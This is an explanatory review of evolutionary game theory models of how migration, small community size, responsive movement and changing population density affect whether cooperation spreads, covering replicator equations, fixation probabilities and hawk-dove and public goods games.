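This is a coordination game. With four rounds, tit-for-tat spreads in an isolated community if more than 20% of its members play it, and disappears if fewer do. With n rounds, the threshold is 1/(2n − 3) for n of at least 3, which gives one third for three rounds and about 6% for ten. With one or two rounds, tit-for-tat always dies out, whatever the migration rate.

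The model is a replicator equation in discrete generations, for N equally large communities whose size is effectively infinite. A fraction m of each community leaves in every generation and spreads evenly over the others. The share z_h of tit-for-tat players in the next generation is

z_h r_h / r̄_h + [m / (N − 1)] Σ_k (z_k − z_h),

where r_h is the payoff to tit-for-tat in community h and r̄_h is the average payoff there.

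In one example, five communities start with 30%, 25%, 18%, 15% and 10% tit-for-tat players. Without migration, tit-for-tat takes over the first two and disappears from the others. At m = 8% it takes over all five, but at m = 20% it disappears everywhere, because the communities mix before selection has had time to act and all end up near their initial average of 19.6%, just below the threshold.

A harder test has six communities, only one of which contains any tit-for-tat players at first. Schweitzer and Behera found that the strategy takes over everywhere only within a narrow range of migration rates:

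| Initial share of tit-for-tat in the first community | Migration rates at which it takes over all six |
|---|---|
| 31% | none |
| 32% | about 7% |
| 40% | 7% to 9.5% |
| 100% | 7% to 15.5% |

If migration is too slow, too few tit-for-tat players arrive in the other communities to push their shares past 20%. If it is too fast, the first community loses its cooperators before they can spread elsewhere. At intermediate rates, cooperators do much better when they are concentrated in one community. A share of 32% in one of six communities is only 5.3% of the whole population, and the same players spread evenly would die out. But with eight or more communities, tit-for-tat cannot take over the others even if everyone in the first community plays it.

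The result about the optimal migration rate thus applies to the spread of a strategy that can already sustain itself where it is common. It is not evidence that migration can sustain cooperation against defectors who always earn more.

### Small communities

Another premise is that communities are so large that chance plays no role. In a small community, a few cooperators may take over by chance. Once all its members cooperate, they earn more than members of an all-defector community, and their strategy may spread to other communities. Chance therefore keeps creating differences between communities, while selection and migration remove them.

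Pires and Broom (2024), in *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities*, modelled this as a random process in a finite population of N communities, each with Q individuals. An individual whose home has d neighbouring places stays home with probability H/(H + d), or visits each neighbouring place with probability 1/(H + d) and then returns. Everyone in the same place plays the game together. The more time individuals spend in the same group, the more often they replace one another, so a strategy can pass between communities even though everyone keeps the same home.

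The rules apply when the home fidelity H is very large. Encounters between communities are then so rare that each community becomes uniform before the next outsider's strategy enters. To take over the population, a cooperator's strategy must first take over its own community, which happens with probability p_C. The number of all-cooperator communities then changes by one at a time. It rises when a cooperator replaces a defector in a neighbouring community and cooperation takes over there, and it falls when a defector replaces a cooperator in a neighbouring community and defection takes over.

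Let f_C and f_D be the fitness of individuals in all-cooperator and all-defector communities, which determines how well they compete to reproduce and survive. Let p_D be the probability that a single defector takes over a community of cooperators. The ratio of downward to upward steps is then

Γ = (f_D / f_C) × (p_D / p_C),

and a single cooperator takes over the whole population with probability

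p_C (1 − Γ) / (1 − Γ^N).

This formula does not depend on the pattern of links between communities. Replacement across a link is equally easy in both directions, so Γ is the same for every link between a cooperating and a defecting community. The arrangement of links affects how long the next step takes, but not whether it is likely to go up or down. The result therefore holds for any connected network of equally sized communities.

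The formula for Γ applies to four of the six update rules that Pires and Broom consider, those in which individuals compete to reproduce or survive across the whole population. Under the other two, individuals compete only with those they meet. In one of these, a random individual dies, and the others compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness and the time they spent with the individual who died. Under these two rules, the ratio f_D / f_C is squared. A cooperator from outside who competes for a place among defectors has an advantage both because cooperators do well at home and because the local defectors do badly, and a defector who competes for a place among cooperators is at a disadvantage for the same reasons.

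Communities of two are the simplest case under this rule. In a mixed pair, each member is equally likely to die, and the survivor then almost always fills the empty place, so p_C and p_D are both 1/2 whatever the payoffs. Suppose there are ten pairs, and members of cooperating pairs have 10% higher fitness than members of defecting pairs. A single cooperator among 19 defectors then has about a 10% chance of taking over, compared with 5% if payoffs made no difference. A single defector among 19 cooperators has a 1.8% chance.

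In larger communities, defectors also have an advantage inside mixed communities, so cooperation must bring a larger benefit. Pires and Broom derived conditions for ten games under weak selection, which means that payoffs have only a small effect on fitness, and for a large number of communities. Selection favours cooperation, in their definition, if a single cooperator is more likely to take over than it would be by chance alone and a single defector is less likely to. For communities of five, the conditions on the ratio of benefit to cost in four of the games are:

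| Game | Competition across the whole population | Competition among those who meet |
|---|---|---|
| Each cooperator pays for a benefit that only the others share | never | above 4 |
| Each cooperator pays for a benefit that everyone shares, including the cooperator | above 5 | above 2.5 |
| Everyone gets the full benefit if anyone cooperates, and cooperators split the cost | above 2.28 | above 0.98 |
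| Hawk-dove: ratio of the resource's value to the cost of fighting | below 1.30 | below 1.94 |

In the first game, cooperating always lowers the cooperator's own payoff, so success here is the clearest evidence that small communities help. With competition among those who meet, the general condition is that the ratio exceeds Q − 1, the number of other people in the community. This matches the rule for large networks in which everyone has Q − 1 neighbours. With few communities, the condition is stricter:

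b/c > (Q − 1) [1 − 2/(NQ)] / [1 − 2(Q − 1)/(NQ)],

where b is the benefit and c the cost. For communities of five, the ratio must exceed 4.6 if there are ten communities and 16 if there are only two.

In the second game, when individuals compete across the whole population, selection favours cooperation only if the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds Q. The cooperator's own share of the benefit, b/Q, is then larger than the cost, so a defector who switched to cooperation would earn more, although the remaining defectors would still earn more than the cooperators beside them. The division into communities therefore favours cooperation only where individuals already gain by cooperating. When individuals compete only with those they meet, the ratio need only exceed Q/2, and between Q/2 and Q selection favours cooperators who would earn more by defecting.

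Smaller communities make cooperation easier in all the public goods games that Pires and Broom studied. In the hawk-dove game, larger communities usually favour doves, because hawks lose more from fighting when many of them are in one place. When individuals compete across the whole population, the highest ratio of value to cost at which doves succeed rises from 0.5 in communities of two to 2.5 in communities of ten.

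The results also depend on the assumption that individuals move regardless of what happens in their group. Pires, Erovenko and Broom (2023) let individuals move strategically in *Network topology and movement cost, not updating mechanism*. In that model, the shape of the network and the cost of moving largely determine whether cooperation evolves, while the update rule seldom matters.

### Moving in response to defectors

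If cooperators move differently from defectors, newcomers are no longer a representative sample of the communities they left, and the extinction argument does not apply. *Sensitivity-Driven Migration and the Evolution of Cooperation in Multi-Player Games* (Kroumi, 2025) analysed a case in which only cooperators respond to local conditions. The model is a random process under weak selection, with many large communities of fixed size. Individuals play a public goods game in groups of n, where each cooperator gives up c to produce a benefit b that all n members share equally.

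In each step, one individual in a randomly chosen community has an offspring, and those with higher payoffs in that community are more likely to be chosen. The offspring usually replaces a random member of its parent's community, but sometimes it migrates and replaces someone in a random community instead. All offspring share a baseline probability of migrating. For the offspring of cooperators, the probability is higher by an amount proportional to

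e(1 − z)^γ,

where z is the local share of cooperators and e is the strength of the response. If γ is small, cooperators' offspring leave more often even when there are only a few defectors. If γ is large, they do so only where defectors are very common.

When migration is uniform, selection favours cooperation only if b/c is greater than n. At that point, a cooperator's own share of the benefit covers the cost, so dividing the population has not helped. When the baseline rate is very low and cooperators respond to defectors, the condition becomes

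b/c > n [1 − (e/c)(2 − γ) / (3γ(γ + 1))].

The response helps cooperation if γ is below 2 and harms it if γ is above 2. With groups of five and e = c, the ratio must exceed 1.67 for γ = 0.5, 4.17 for γ = 1 and 5.14 for γ = 3.

A higher baseline rate weakens the effect. For γ = 1, the required ratio rises from 4.17 to 4.44 with an average of one baseline migrant per N births in a community of N members, and to 4.86 with ten. For γ = 3, the response starts to help above about 2.6 baseline migrants per N births, but even at the best rate, about 8.3, the required ratio falls only from 5 to 4.98.

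Kroumi explains the benefit of a sensitive response by saying that cooperators escape from defectors and form clusters. But in the equations, every community produces offspring at the same rate, however much its members earn, so a cluster of cooperators gains nothing from its higher payoffs. The benefit seems to come instead from which individuals the offspring replace. If 80% of a community are cooperators, a cooperator's offspring that stays there replaces another cooperator 80% of the time. If only 40% of the whole population are cooperators, an offspring that leaves replaces a cooperator only 40% of the time. Leaving therefore helps cooperation spread when cooperators are more common locally than elsewhere, and hurts it when they are rarer. A low γ leads many offspring to leave communities rich in cooperators, while a high γ concentrates departures where cooperators are rare.

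This also explains why the benefit b does not appear in the migration term. With e = c and γ below about 0.39, the required ratio is negative, so cooperators would spread even if their contributions benefited nobody. The model shows that a difference in migration can make a costly strategy spread, but it gives little support to the idea that cooperators succeed by finding one another.

Athena Aktipis tested the Walk Away rule in *Is cooperation viable in mobile organisms?* (2011). Under this rule, individuals playing a public goods game stay in a group if its returns are above some threshold and leave otherwise. *Principles of cooperation across systems* describes this as a social version of a foraging rule, in which an animal stays in a good place and leaves a bad one. Individuals can follow the Walk Away rule without remembering individual partners or knowing about other groups.

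Aktipis used agent-based simulations, which follow every individual in a finite population. Cooperators had an advantage when the threshold was high, meaning that individuals tolerated few defectors. A high threshold at first made individuals move constantly among many small, short-lived groups. As cooperators became more common, individuals moved less and the groups became large and stable.

If everyone in a group receives the same return and has the same threshold, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to leave, so the rule is strategy-independent. In very large groups, it could not then prevent cooperation from dying out. Cooperation therefore probably depends on the groups starting small, because chance can make some small groups much more cooperative than others. The rule then keeps the cooperative groups together and breaks up the rest.

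*Opportunity cost of walking away in the spatial iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes simulations in which selection sometimes favours forgiving a partner over leaving, depending on population density, how often individuals make mistakes, and how far their offspring disperse. An individual who leaves after a partner's accidental defection, for example, gives up a relationship that might have remained beneficial.

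In experiments with people, too, defectors can cause difficulty by following cooperators. In the public goods experiments of *Mobility and Cooperation*, the more cooperative subjects kept leaving the less cooperative ones, who then tried to join cooperative groups and benefit from their contributions. *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* found that the ability to move did not seem to raise cooperation among people placed in a simulated space. Its explanation is that moving changes several relationships at once, so a player who leaves a defector also leaves any cooperators nearby.

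### When population density changes

The models so far either fix the size of communities or leave out crowding. If density can change, the number of cooperators may grow even if they remain a minority. Yao, Xu and Cooney (2025) studied this in *Pattern Formation in Agent-Based and PDE Models for Evolutionary Games*, using a hawk-dove game in which doves are the cooperators. A resource is worth 4 and a fight costs 6, so hawks earn −1 against hawks and 4 against doves, while doves earn 0 against hawks and 2 against doves.

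Each strategy grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus 0.001 times the number of individuals in the same place. If nobody moves, the share of hawks follows the ordinary replicator equation, and the total population follows a separate equation for growth under crowding. Every place then settles at about 444 hawks and 222 doves, each with a payoff of 2/3. Yao and colleagues added movement in two models, a random process with 100 places in a row and a deterministic equation for densities along a continuous line.

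When individuals move at random, the uniform state breaks up into crowded and sparse areas if hawks move about 50 times as fast as doves. Where doves happen to be more common, both strategies earn more and multiply, but the additional hawks soon spread out too widely to overwhelm the doves there. In both models, the average numbers and payoffs of hawks and doves rise above their levels in the uniform state. The higher payoffs do not lead to faster growth in the long run, because once numbers have settled, each strategy's average payoff only balances the crowding that its players experience.

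Yao and colleagues then let individuals prefer neighbouring places where their own strategy earns more. Such movement could help the better convention in the coordination game, but here it lowered payoffs in the random process. When both strategies moved equally often and doves responded strongly enough to payoffs, patterns appeared, but the total population and the average payoff fell below their levels in the uniform state. Doves earned more than hawks, but both earned less than before.

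The deterministic equation could not confirm this result. When hawks and doves move randomly at equal rates, the population in this model either stays uniform or develops differences over arbitrarily short distances, so patterns have no definite scale. Patterns with a definite scale appear when hawks also move faster at random than doves. In that case, stronger responses to payoffs by doves increase the number of doves and reduce the number of hawks in both models, but average payoffs rise in the deterministic model and fall in the random one. It therefore remains uncertain whether payoff-driven movement makes the population better off.

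Density can also change the game. In a public goods game, a low density makes it harder to gather a full group. If a group has S members and every unit contributed produces r units for the group to share, a contributor gets back r/S units for each unit they give, according to EvoLudo, a website of interactive simulations. Contributors get back more than they give when S is smaller than r. Defectors reduce the density, which makes groups smaller and gives cooperators a chance to recover.

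*Diffusion-induced instabilities promote cooperation in eco-evolutionary networks* (Roy, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) combines this feedback with movement. Its deterministic model has 1,000 places with an average of ten links each, though a few have many more. Groups have up to 30 members, and r is 4. Within each place, the share of cooperators follows a replicator equation whose speed is proportional to the amount of free space.

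Without movement, cooperators occupy 2.0% of the space and defectors 10.2%. At these densities, the average group has about 3.7 members, and cooperators and defectors do equally well. Changes in density alone therefore allow cooperators to survive, but only as 16% of the population.

If both strategies move at random and defectors move more than about 17.55 times as fast as cooperators, this uniform state becomes unstable. Roy and colleagues simulated a case in which defectors move 100 times as fast. The average density of cooperators rose fivefold, to 10.2%, while that of defectors rose to 16.7%. Cooperators became the majority in about 35% of places. Places with many links were more likely to have a cooperative majority, but the correlation was weak (about 0.17), and defectors remained the majority in some of the best-connected places.

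The pattern can persist after the conditions that created it are gone. When Roy and colleagues started from an established pattern and gradually slowed the defectors, clusters of cooperators survived even when defectors moved only 8.6 times as fast as cooperators. A larger r did not always help cooperators, since defectors also gain from more productive contributions.

Cooperators benefit here from moving much less than defectors, whereas in Kroumi's model they could benefit from moving more. The models differ in whether a cooperative community can grow. When its size is fixed, the offspring of cooperators who stay mostly replace other cooperators, but when it can grow, those offspring can increase its size, while much of the growth of defectors who move quickly happens in other communities.
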